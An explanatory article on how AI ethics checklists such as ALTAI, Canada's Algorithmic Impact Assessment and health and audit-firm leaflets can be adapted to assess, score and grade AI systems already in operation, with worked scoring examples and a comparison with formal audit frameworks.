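# Ethics checklists as a way to audit and grade AI systems in operation

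## What an ethics checklist is, and why it is used on running systems

An ethics checklist for artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed list of questions or requirements, based on ethical principles such as fairness or privacy, that someone answers about one AI system. Most of these lists began as aids for people designing a system. An assessor can also ask the same questions about a system in operation, meaning one in real use, including live trials, and turn the answers into findings, a score or a grade. Such a system usually involves two organisations, the provider that builds it and the deployer that puts it to use. For example, a firm that writes software for reading X-rays is the provider, and a hospital that buys the software is the deployer.

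### From principles to questions

Between 2016 and 2022, governments, companies and international bodies published many statements of AI principles. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) gathered 100 sets of principles from 29 countries and found that countries cited transparency most. They also found the principles too abstract and too dependent on local context to apply easily. Of the 121 attempts at implementation in their sample, 28 were pieces of software, 26 were guidelines, 16 were assessments of algorithms and only six were checklists.

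Phrasing a principle as a question makes it more definite. An engineer told that a system should be fair has no obvious next step, but can answer a question about which groups of people the team tested the system on, even if the team didn't test it on any.

The best-known European list of this kind is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 started from four ethical principles, derived seven requirements from them, and attached a set of questions to each requirement. The Commission then piloted the questions from June to December 2019 through two public questionnaires, fifty in-depth interviews with companies and an online forum. On its website, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial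 Intelligence*, the group describes what it changed in response. It shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, cut adjectives that readers could interpret in different ways, and separated legal obligations from recommendations. The final version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, appeared in July 2020. Its seven requirements are:

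1. Human agency and oversight: whether people know they are dealing with a machine, rely on it too much, and can stop it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: attacks, faults, accuracy and fallback plans.
3. Privacy and data governance: the handling of personal and other data.
4. Transparency: whether anyone can trace and explain the system's decisions, and whether users know its limits.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: bias, accessibility, and consultation with the people affected.
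6. Societal and environmental well-being: energy use, jobs and skills, and effects on democracy.
7. Accountability: openness to audit, management of risks, and redress for people whom the system harms.

A large share of ALTAI's questions begin with "Did you". Those under the first requirement include "Did you take measures to minimise the risk of addiction?", those under the fifth include "Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases?", and those under the seventh include "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" A truthful yes shows that a team took some measure or ran some test, but not whether the measure worked.

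The web version of ALTAI uses scoring rules to turn the answers into a chart of adherence to the seven requirements, and adds a list of recommendations. In *How to complete ALTAI*, the expert group describes the chart as the organisation's own assessment, meant solely for finding areas to improve, and promises that the results stay confidential. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements, and it invites organisations to choose the questions relevant to their system and add others. This suits a tool for reflection, but anyone comparing two systems has to check first that both organisations answered the same questions.

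Other lists follow the same pattern. The *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), whose stated purpose is to support the ethical development of AI, divides Australia's eight AI ethics principles into 26 categories and 65 sub-categories of risk, with questions under each. *E-LENS* (2025), which borrows from ALTAI, goes further by proposing a checklist for each principle to audit whether a system complies with it. Its precedent is biomedical research, where ethics questionnaires are the standard form of oversight, although the paper concedes that they have theoretical weaknesses there.

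### What changes when the system is already running

The expert group wrote ALTAI for AI systems that an organisation has "developed, deployed, procured or used", which includes running systems. Its wording fits a running system less well, because a designer can answer "Did you consider X?" from memory. Someone assessing a live system needs to ask "What shows that X is so?" and get the answer from records, tests or the people who deal with the system. The three ALTAI questions quoted above could be reworded as follows.

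| ALTAI's question | A version for a running system | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did you take measures to minimise the risk of addiction? | How many users show signs of compulsive use? | Usage logs, user surveys, complaints |
| Did you test for specific target groups or problematic use cases? | How often does the system err for each group it now affects? | Outcomes of real cases, broken down by group |
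| Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties? | Who has examined the system independently, and with what access? | The audit report and the terms of the audit |

Some checklist questions become much less useful after launch. For instance, ALTAI asks, "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" During design, that question can change the choice. Two years later, the answer only records how the choice was made, and the deployer's remaining options are mostly to change how staff use the system, ask the provider for a new version, or withdraw the system.

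But there is also a large gain, because outcomes can now be observed. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* that a system that meets one technical definition of fairness in testing may still be unfair in use. They also mention New York City's AI chatbot, which encouraged businesses to break the law. A fault like that is visible in the chatbot's replies, whether or not its designers considered it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that an evaluation has to cover the interface, the organisation's policies and real users as well as the model (the trained program at the system's core). According to the paper, the question of whether a system improved access or reduced unfairness usually goes unanswered because no one is required to answer it.

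Researchers, journalists and regulators can also question a running system, often without help from the people who built it. They have less reason than the builders to give flattering answers, but usually far less information. Without access to the code or the training data, they may have to work from the system's inputs and outputs.

Insiders can also lack information. Many deployers buy their AI and may not know how it works. *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026) reports that staff at a Norwegian second-hand marketplace could not answer several of ALTAI's questions about a recommender they had bought. Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found that most served designers and developers, chiefly for work on data, modelling and testing, while comparatively few served deployers. Assessors of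 live systems will therefore often have to adapt a list written for someone else.

A running system also changes. Providers update the model, engineers change the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to come with the assumptions it rests on, and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold. For a checklist, this means recording at least a date and a version number beside each answer.

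### Self-assessment, impact assessment and audit

The same question can appear in three exercises, and the answer deserves more or less weight depending on who gives it, when, and on what evidence.

In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system answers the checklist itself, using a tool such as ALTAI. A recent example is AgeX, software that estimates a person's age from panoramic dental images. Its developers scored it with ALTAI and describe the result in *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026). The lowest marks were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. In response, the developers added a disclaimer to the software affirming their respect for human autonomy. They concluded that no change was necessary for the five higher-scoring requirements. The same people answered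 the questions, read the score and decided how much action it required, with no input from outside the team.

An impact assessment is a structured forecast of a system's effects, which an organisation normally makes before use and updates later. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) traces the method to environmental and data protection law, and assigns the work to those who create or commission the system. The EU's AI Act makes such an assessment a legal duty for public bodies, private providers of public services and some other deployers of high-risk systems. Under *Article 27*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, they must set out before first use which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm it may do them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong. They must update the assessment when the facts change, and the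 EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire to help. According to the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, amendments in 2026 kept this duty but delayed many of the Act's high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027. ALTAI treats an impact assessment as separate from its own checklist, and advises organisations to assess the impact on fundamental rights first.

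An audit is an evaluation of a system against criteria set beforehand, based on evidence, by someone able to report unwelcome findings. A criterion is the standard for judging an answer, for example "the deployer measures and publishes error rates by group". ALTAI's glossary likewise defines an audit as an independent examination that gives assurance to third parties, so by that definition ALTAI itself is not an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK distinguish a bias audit, which tests one hypothesis about a system's outputs, from a regulatory inspection, which checks a whole system against rules and needs the cooperation of the organisation running it. For the most advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors get deep access to non-public information, because outsiders have good reason to doubt companies that are "grading their own homework". A company can run the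 same tests on its own system with better access than most outsiders, but it loses some of the accountability that comes with independence.

### How a checklist could reduce harm

People publish ethics checklists in the hope that fewer people will come to harm. Between a completed form and that result lie four steps:

1. Someone answers a question truthfully.
2. The answer brings a problem to light.
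3. The provider or deployer fixes the problem.
4. The system harms people less as a result.

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. When asked about error rates, an official admits that nobody has compared them between groups. The council compares them and finds that the system wrongly flags disabled claimants more often than others. It has the provider correct the system, and fewer disabled people lose their payments by mistake.

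This process can fail at any step. The official may not know the answer, or may prefer not to give it. A truthful answer may also fail to reveal a problem, as when a team has adopted a procedure against over-reliance but users over-rely on the system anyway. Organisations sometimes learn of a problem and carry on. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK note that Facebook commissioned a human rights impact assessment of its systems in Myanmar and then acted against the assessment's recommendations. Even a repair may do little for the people affected. Adding a disclaimer like the one in AgeX changes the software, but nobody knows whether it changes how people use an age estimate until someone checks.

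The last link is the hardest to observe. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for calls about child welfare in 2016, and researchers at Stanford later compared outcomes before and after. *Examining the Black Box* reports that decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate and decisions not to investigate slightly less so. The researchers saw a need for more work to relate these changes to children's safety and well-being. Their study measured the effect of an AI system. To show that a checklist reduced harm, a study would also have to connect the system to the checklist questions somebody had answered about it.

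*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) distinguishes between a tool's usability and its effectiveness. Usability is the ease with which particular groups can put the tool into practice. Effectiveness is the extent to which a causal relationship can be established between using the tool and a desired outcome in a given context. A tool can be usable without being effective. Making a tool more usable may even make it less effective, since a checklist that fits smoothly into a team's routine is pleasant to use, but many such tools are meant to interrupt that routine.

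Each link needs its own evidence. If staff find a checklist clear and complete it without trouble, that shows the checklist is usable, but their answers may still be false. An experiment in which people with a checklist notice more problems supports only the second link. The third requires a record of repairs that would not have happened without the checklist, and the fourth requires data on the people the system affects.

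Most published evaluations stop early in this sequence. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications about 27 responsible-AI tools, of which software toolkits were the most common kind. Only four of the publications discussed effectiveness directly. The typical study was small and had individuals try a tool alone in a laboratory setting. In the larger review by Kuehnert and colleagues, only 36.3% of the tools came with any evidence that their makers had checked usability or effectiveness. The reviewers counted even a hypothetical case study as a check, so the share of tools with a measured effect on a real system is presumably much lower.

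## From questions to a grade: evidence, scoring and thresholds

To turn a list of questions into a grade, somebody has to decide which system is being graded, what counts as a good answer, what evidence each answer needs and how to add up the answers. Published instruments differ on these points and leave some of them to the user. The same answers about the same system can score 60% or 83%, depending on the rules for missing answers and missing evidence.

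### Naming the system, the version and the use

"The council's benefits software" is too vague to grade, because it could mean the trained model, the program in which caseworkers see the model's score, or the office routine for claims with a high score. Each of these can change while the others stay the same. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) distinguishes the model from the system, which is the whole technology with its data feeds and interface, and from the process, which is everything that happens to a case from its arrival to the use of the decision. Galdon Clavell wrote the checklist as an outside expert for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing* page, the Spanish authority initiated the project, and the documents do not necessarily reflect the board's position.

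An inspector following this checklist records the component's name or code, version and creation date. The inspector also looks for a version history that includes the training parameters, and for a digital signature over the whole package, which would reveal tampering.

The use must be defined just as precisely. *Proposal for AI leaflets* (Galdon Clavell, 2024) describes a public information sheet for AI systems, modelled on the leaflet in a packet of medicine. Its fields include the date the system began operating, how much it influences the decision, and "excluded uses" that it was not designed for. Suppose a council buys a tool to pick out claims for a fraud check, and later uses the same score to decide which claims to pay first. A grade for the fraud check does not cover the new use, even if the software is identical.

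### Rewording or dropping design-stage questions

Canadian federal departments must complete an official questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. They complete it when design begins and again before the system goes live. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) therefore lists two versions of many questions, one starting "Will you" and the other "Have you". The later version of the question about testing the system on different groups has follow-ups, since a yes alone would not reveal the results. The department must state whether it found differences in performance, whether they are justified and whether it has dealt with the consequences.

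The assessor also has to check which answer to each question is the good one. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024), written for health care organisations and the developers who supply them, has 60 criteria for systems already in full use. For many of them yes is the good answer, such as whether someone has a plan for tracking safety risks. But the list also includes "Are there indications that users are disregarding the AI solution in their workflow?" Mixing the two kinds of question does little harm there because a human reviewer judges each criterion, but a simple count of yeses would add a point for a system that staff ignore. USAID's *Checklist for AI Deployment*, from the former US foreign aid agency, does count yeses. On one of its sub-questions, a government gets credit if it has datasets it has not used strategically in making decisions.

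Some checklist questions have no useful version for a system already in operation, and an assessor can drop them. Galdon Clavell concedes that an audit of an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist, but an assessor can bring that question back by asking whether the system does better than whatever it replaced. The Coalition for Health AI, for example, asks whether anyone has compared the system with the usual standard of care.

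### Attaching a criterion, evidence and a responsible person

Each remaining question needs a criterion. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) uses ideas from safety engineering to connect criteria with harm. An attribute is an observable property of a system, such as how often it wrongly flags a claimant, and the criterion sets a limit for it. When the attribute goes outside that limit, there is a hazard, which can lead to harm, such as a family missing its rent. The paper reviewed 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers and found little guidance on which thresholds should prompt changes to a system, so assessors will often have to choose the thresholds themselves.

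The choice of statistic can decide whether a system passes. Galdon Clavell's audit checklist suggests starting with the difference between two groups' rates and the ratio between them. If a system wrongly flags 6% of disabled claimants and 3% of other claimants, the difference is three percentage points and the ratio is 2. The system would pass a criterion that allowed a difference of up to five points but fail one that allowed a ratio of up to 1.25. Both numbers are correct, but only the ratio makes it obvious that disabled claimants are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

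For the same reason, the assessor should fix the threshold before seeing the results. The audit company Eticas does this in its *AI Audit Leaflet*, a demonstration leaflet for a system that assesses people's skills for employers. The auditor declared in advance that a gap of 0.5 points matters in practice. The largest gap between Spanish dialects is 0.4 points, which is within the limit, but a gap related to gender expression is 0.6, which exceeds it. The system gets a C for bias and fairness. An auditor who chose the limit afterwards could have set it at 0.7 and reported that both gaps were acceptable.

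Once the criterion is clear, the assessor can specify the evidence. Here is how one item might look for an invented benefits-screening system.

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the system about as accurate for disabled claimants as for others? |
| Criterion | Over the past 12 months, the share of disabled claimants wrongly flagged was at most 1.25 times the share of other claimants |
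| Evidence | Case records showing whom the system flagged and whom investigators later cleared |
| Supplier | The council's data team |
| Judge | A reviewer outside that team, who recalculates the ratio from the records |

Instruments differ in how much proof they require. *An abbreviated assessment list* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021), from Umeå University in Sweden, cuts ALTAI down to 15 questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. An organisation can claim the full 2 points if it has dealt with the issue and could provide evidence on request. The paper warns that the result does not fully measure the system's quality, and only reflects how far the organisation understands and cares about the system's trustworthiness. Galdon Clavell's audit checklist is stricter. It tells the inspector to "look for evidence" on every group of questions, and includes a table of documents such as impact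 assessments, data-sharing agreements and ethics approvals. For each document, the inspector enters a link or reference if it is available, and a justification if it isn't.

The Coalition for Health AI also divides the work between a *reporter* and a *reviewer*. The reporter collects documents and explanations from "providers of evidence", such as data engineers and clinicians, and logs each document's source and location. The reviewer then judges separately whether the reporter supplied evidence and whether the system meets the criterion.

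A sample entry in the form shows why the second judgement is necessary. The question is whether the organisation will compare patients' outcomes across social groups to ensure fairness. The reporter writes that it has done so, and that outcomes were similar except among Black patients, who had more emergency admissions after discharge at the same risk threshold. A simple yes would be true, since the organisation made the comparison, but the reviewer marks the criterion as only partly met, records the worse outcomes for Black patients and asks how the team chose the threshold. The reviewer may be an executive of the same organisation, although the coalition would ideally like an external review as well.

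### What documents cannot show

Documents are good evidence for some items. A contract shows who owns the data, and an appointment letter shows that the council has a data protection officer. But a policy that lets caseworkers overrule the system does not show that they ever do. For items about how the software or the staff behave, the assessor needs to examine what they actually do.

**Tests** suit questions about accuracy, security and differences between groups. An assessor can give the system pairs of cases that differ in only one characteristic and compare the results. The test still has to match the question. In December 2025, auditors examined Career Scoops, a chatbot that gives career advice to American school pupils. According to Eticas' *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), they found no significant differences in the sentiment of its replies by gender, age or location. They did not compare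 the careers it recommended, so its replies could have been equally warm to girls and boys while recommending nursing more often to girls. Eticas now proposes giving the chatbot pupil profiles that differ only in gender or race and comparing the recommended careers.

Ready-made tests also leave gaps. Among the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed, 57% assess the model and 43% its output, but only 25% assess what happens between the output and the user. (Some measures fall into more than one group.) An assessor of a live system will find far more ways to test a model for fairness than to test whether a caseworker questions its advice.

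**Logs** can fill part of that gap. The Canadian questionnaire has items on whether an audit trail records every recommendation, the exact version of the system behind each decision, and every time someone overrode the system. If the council's log shows four overrides in 10,000 cases, the system may be excellent, or the staff may be approving whatever appears on the screen. To find out which, the assessor could put deliberate errors into practice cases and count how many the caseworkers catch. The Coalition for Health AI likewise has an item on measuring automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, for example by tracking what users decide after the system gives an incorrect result.

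Complaints and appeals can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Galdon Clavell's leaflet has a field for the number of requests for redress and their outcomes, including how often the organisation changed its decision. A low number of appeals may only mean that few people know they can appeal. An assessor can check for this by interviewing people whose claims the council refused.

For high-risk systems, Galdon Clavell's checklist recommends an adversarial audit after launch, in which the auditor gathers data without relying on the organisation. The auditor might interview users, collect results from the web or create fake profiles to see how the system treats them. The audit can uncover new problems and check whether the information the organisation supplied was complete and accurate.

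Even a good checklist can give points for the wrong kind of evidence. One of the Umeå questions is whether the organisation ensures that users can operate the system correctly. Complete built-in help earns 2 points, the top score, and help on a website earns 1. Neither answer shows whether users operate the system correctly, which an assessor could find out by watching ten users work with it.

### Handling "unknown" and "not applicable"

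A question is not applicable if it has no bearing on the system. For example, a question about medical devices doesn't apply to a benefits tool. It is fair to leave such a question out of the total and record why. An answer is unknown if the question applies but nobody can answer it. When the system is already in use, an unknown answer is often a finding in itself. For example, a council that doesn't know its system's error rates after two years of use can't tell whether they are too high.

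The Coalition for Health AI lets reporters write "N/A" or "Cannot Complete", with a comment for either. The Umeå list is less clear. Its general instructions give 0 points to an issue the organisation considers irrelevant, but its individual questions offer a separate "N/A". Suppose an organisation gets full marks on 11 questions and considers the other four irrelevant. It scores 22 out of 30 (73%) under the general instructions, but 22 out of 22 if it leaves the four questions out.

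The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the AIA, tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for questions about risk it means choosing the least worrying answer. A department that does not know how long the effects of a wrong decision might last would therefore record that they are brief. The 2025 wording adds an "Unsure" option to a few questions, including one on bias in the training data, and requires the department to explain its uncertainty.

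### Choosing a scoring rule

The simplest scoring rule is to count the yes answers. USAID's checklist has six sections of five yes/no items, each worth one point. Some items have sub-questions, and an organisation gets the full point if it answers yes to at least half of them. The item on data quality has four: a process for testing data for bias, a periodic analysis by gender, clear accountability for the system, and publication of the datasets. A government that has assigned accountability and published its datasets gets the point for data quality, even if nobody has tested the data for bias.

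USAID's first section covers the country's rules and institutions, such as whether the government has an AI strategy or recognises data protection. A careful system and a reckless one in the same country could both score all five points.

Canada's AIA uses points in the opposite direction, so that a high score means more risk. It has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, which produce the raw impact score. Another 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points, produce the mitigation score. The current score then depends on the mitigation score:

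- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, current score = raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% of its maximum or more, current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.

The current score, as a percentage, corresponds to one of four impact levels. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75% and Level IV (very high) up to 100%. The level determines the department's duties, including the kind of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions.

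Under this formula, a single mitigation point can change a project's level. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 61 or fewer mitigation points, its current score stays at 90. With 62, the score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the project moves down to Level II. One more safeguard can therefore reduce the department's duties.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system list a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, which put the system at Level I. Peer review was not required at that level. The result indicates that the system's expected impact is small, but it is not a grade, because it does not show that anyone has found the system accurate or fair.

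Any scheme that adds up points contains weights, even if nobody chose them. If a checklist has ten questions on privacy and two on fairness, privacy counts five times as much. In the Canadian tool, the questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact on people and the environment.

### A worked example

In an invented example of how these rules work, an assessor checks a council's benefits-screening system against 20 items, five each on privacy, human oversight, transparency and fairness. The answer is "yes" for all the privacy and oversight items, four of the transparency items and one of the fairness items. Of the other four fairness answers, two are "no" and two are "unknown". The assessor then finds that three of the "yes" answers, all outside fairness, have no evidence behind them.

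| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every yes and count unknowns as failures | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |
| Accept every yes and leave out unknowns | 15 ÷ 18 | 83% |
| Reject yeses without evidence and count unknowns as failures | 12 ÷ 20 | 60% |

The system is the same in all three rows. If the council requires a score of 70% to keep using it, the system stays in use under the first two rules but not under the third. None of the three percentages shows that the system met only one of the five fairness items.

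A total like this is a compensatory score, meaning that strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. Here, ten good answers on privacy and oversight make up for four missing or bad ones on fairness. This is harder to defend than in a product review, where a buyer might reasonably accept a poor camera on a phone with a great battery, because a good council privacy policy does not help a disabled claimant who wrongly loses a payment.

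Giving fairness more weight helps only a little. If each fairness item counts double, the first score falls from 75% to 64% (16 points out of 25). The council would have to triple the weight to bring it below 60%, and even then a reader who saw only the total would not know where the weakness was.

Leaving out the unknown answers causes a separate problem, because it assumes that the system would do as well on those items as on the rest, where it scored 83%. But the system met only one of the three fairness items with a definite answer. Worse, the rule rewards the council for not investigating. If the council had never looked into the two fairness items that the system failed, it could have answered "unknown" to those as well, and the score would have risen to 15 out of 16, or 94%. It would be more honest to report a range, which with the original answers runs from 75% if both unknowns turn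 out badly to 85% if both turn out well.

### Setting must-pass items

A must-pass rule deals with the weakness directly. Suppose the council requires the system to meet at least three of the five fairness items, with unknowns counted as failures. The system meets only one, so it fails under all three scoring rules, whatever its total. Counting unknowns as failures is essential. If the rule instead required at least 60% of the fairness items with a definite answer, the council could again replace its two noes with unknowns and pass with one out of one.

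The makers of several labels have tried to prevent this kind of offsetting. Galdon Clavell (2024), in *Proposal for Algo-scores*, decides against copying Nutri-Score, the European food label that subtracts points for fibre and protein from points for sugar and salt, because good practices could then compensate for bad ones. The same document describes an AI ethics label from 2019 that rates six values separately from A to G, with minimum requirements for each rating. A buyer could see, for example, that a system had an A for privacy and an F for justice. According to Galdon Clavell, though, the label never caught on.

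Galdon Clavell sketches a letter scale like the one on fridge energy labels. AI has no agreed unit comparable to watts, so the letter would depend on which tasks and documents the organisation had completed, with up to three plus signs for extras such as independent verification. Completed tasks and documents would be easier to check than fairness itself, but an organisation might raise its grade by holding regular bias audits even if they kept finding the same bias.

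The Eticas draft of March 2026, which develops the leaflet idea, gets closer to grading the results. The auditor gives each check a severity from 0 to 5 (worst). Some severities come from measurements, such as the rate of factual errors, others from counts, such as how many required documents exist, and others from the auditor's judgement. The auditor then goes down the following list and stops at the first pattern that fits.

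| Pattern of severities | Grade |
|---|---|
| At least one 5, and at least half the checks at 3 or more | E |
| At least one 5, or at least half the checks at 4 or more | D |
| At least one 4, or at least half the checks at 3 or more | C |
| Nothing above 2, and fewer than half the checks at 2 or more | A |
| Anything else | B |

A system with severities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 has an average severity of 1, but the single 5 gives it a D. A system with five 2s has a worse average, 2, but gets a B. Under these rules, one critical problem lowers the grade more than several minor ones.

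Elsewhere in the draft, good grades can still partly offset bad ones. For automated decision systems, Eticas grades the data, the model and the live system separately, then averages the grades, rounding towards the worse one. If any stage has a D or an E, the overall grade cannot be better than C. A system with an A for its data, an A for its model and a D in live use therefore gets a C, which Eticas defines as "moderate issues". For chatbots and other systems built on language models, Eticas assesses only the deployed system, so a D in live use would be the overall grade. The D would probably be more useful than the C to someone deciding whether to keep a system running.

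A must-pass item can fail a whole system because of a few chance errors. If only 40 disabled people claimed benefits last year, for example, one or two mistakes could push the ratio over its limit. It makes sense to reserve the rule for failures that no other strength can make up for, such as a clear breach of the law or staff having no way to stop the system, and to require enough data for a firm answer. With too many must-pass items, almost every system fails and people stop paying attention. USAID advises users to reconsider the project's feasibility or design if any section scores below 5, so even a system with 29 points out of 30 triggers the warning.

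An audit can also do without a total score. The Coalition for Health AI states that its checklist is not a pass-or-fail test. The reviewer summarises the findings, including benefits and limitations, and the organisation uses the summary to decide whether to go ahead. *E-LENS* proposes building an assurance case, a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries. The case starts from the ethical requirements of the system's users and gives evidence for each claim that the system meets them. Ethics experts or regulators then validate that evidence. Both approaches preserve more detail than a letter or a percentage, but they make it harder to compare 50 systems quickly.

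### Deciding when the grade expires

A grade needs an expiry date because AI systems change while in operation. Galdon Clavell wants organisations to revisit a leaflet after any major change to the system, and sooner if the system uses unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without human labels. Canadian departments must update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The official guide suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or fall into either of the two highest impact levels.

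Changes outside the software can make a grade out of date too. Suppose a recession brings in many first-time claimants whose finances differ from those in the training data. The error rate may rise even though the model hasn't changed. Engineers call this drift, and the Coalition for Health AI has an item on whether the organisation has defined and justified a threshold for significant drift. Crossing that threshold would be a sensible reason to suspend the grade, as would a serious incident or a rise in successful appeals.

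Answers can expire at different times. If the provider updates the benefits model, the old error rates and tests for differences between groups no longer count, but the council's appeal procedure may be unaffected. An assessor who has noted which version and evidence each answer depends on can repeat only the parts the update affected. An organisation should still set an expiry date for the whole grade, because staff leave, habits change and small updates add up.

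The checklist can change as well. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide listed 51 risk questions and 34 safeguard questions, and the May 2026 edition lists 65 and 41. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the Canadian tool calls it a work in progress. Eticas began revising its severity bands and grading rules in a new draft two months after the March version. A system could therefore move from a C to a B without improving, only because its second assessor used newer rules. To make two grades comparable, an assessor has to record the versions of both the checklist and the system, and rescore the old answers under the new rules where the evidence allows.

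## How checklists compare with formal audit frameworks

A council can use careful rules to score its benefits-screening system without anyone outside the council checking the answers. Formal audit frameworks add people, documents and procedures to check them. However, some frameworks rely on the organisation's own staff, some involve no software tests, and one of the best known certifies an organisation rather than an AI system.

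Ayling and Chapman (2021), in *Putting AI Ethics to Work*, compared practical AI ethics tools, such as checklists and questionnaires, with older methods of audit and impact assessment used in fields like finance, engineering, privacy and environmental protection. They excluded documents that only stated principles. The main gaps were that few of the AI tools gave a role to people outside the organisation, including those affected by a system, and few provided for independent checks of the answers.

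### An internal audit, stage by stage

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, propose an audit that a company's own audit team carries out before a product launches. They divide the process into five stages and call it "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
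| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | The company's ethical principles, the product requirements, an ethical review of the use, a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built each part, interview them and start a list of possible failures | A map of the people involved, a map of the system, records of earlier versions, interview findings |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | An audit checklist, model cards, datasheets |
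| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Results of adversarial tests, an ethical risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | An updated risk analysis, a repair plan, a design history file, a summary report |

A model card describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people. A datasheet similarly describes a dataset, including how it was collected. The design history file, which comes from the medical device industry, gathers all the records so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions.

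The list of possible failures comes from a method in safety engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. The team works out in advance how the system could go wrong and what would follow, and the auditors direct their tests at the worst possibilities. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical projects. One is a tool that screens families for child abuse. If it missed a case, a child could die, and a false alarm could break up a family. The other is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. It might not work for people with autism, or for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common.

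In the testing stage, the auditors rate each risk high, mid or low. They estimate its likelihood from how often the system failed under attack, and its severity from the earlier interviews and the social impact assessment. In the last stage, they and the engineers decide what to do. The photo-booth company might retrain its model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the automatic trigger. The child-abuse project might stall, or the company might cancel it.

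An auditor could take a running system through the same five stages, and the paper recommends adversarial tests for launched products too, but the records would often be incomplete. Even during development, documents may be scattered across teams or missing. The auditors can then write any missing documents themselves or make the product team do it. A document written afterward can describe the system accurately, but it is poor evidence of what the team considered when it made its choices.

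The paper sets no threshold for how equal a system's results for different groups must be. It also concedes that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. Both of its cases are invented, so they illustrate how the audit should work but are not evidence that it does.

### Ethics-based auditing and capAI

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines ethics-based auditing more broadly, as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department or a technical system, so an organisation can truthfully say it has had an ethics-based audit even if nobody examined any software.

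The paper distinguishes three kinds of audit. For the council's benefits system, a functionality audit would examine why it flags the claimants it does and whether that reasoning makes sense. A code audit would review the program itself. An impact audit would investigate how the system affects claimants, including how badly and how often. The paper recommends combining all three and continuing them after launch.

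The auditor must be independent of the regular chain of command, which rules out the manager who bought the system but not a separate audit department in the same organisation. The organisation can also set the criteria. Mökander and colleagues let it choose any coherent and justifiable set of principles, but think it should justify its choice in public. They mention ALTAI as a list that could feed into such an audit. However, a company that writes its own principles can leave out the ones it would fail, and an independent auditor who checks only those principles will not correct the omission.

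The paper sets seven criteria for a good procedure, which it describes as aspirational:

- It treats the system as part of its social setting.
- It records decisions and who is responsible for them.
- It helps link unethical behaviour to proportionate sanctions.
- It fits the organisation's strategy and incentives.
- The auditor and the organisation work together.
- It continues over time.
- Its findings lead to changes in the system.

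Many audits, like self-assessments such as ALTAI, carry no sanctions. An ethics-based audit supplies information but does not tell managers how to act on it, and the paper warns that a powerful company may be able to avoid making repairs. Even independent auditors can lack data. For example, if they don't know which claimants are disabled, they cannot tell whether the system treats disabled people worse.

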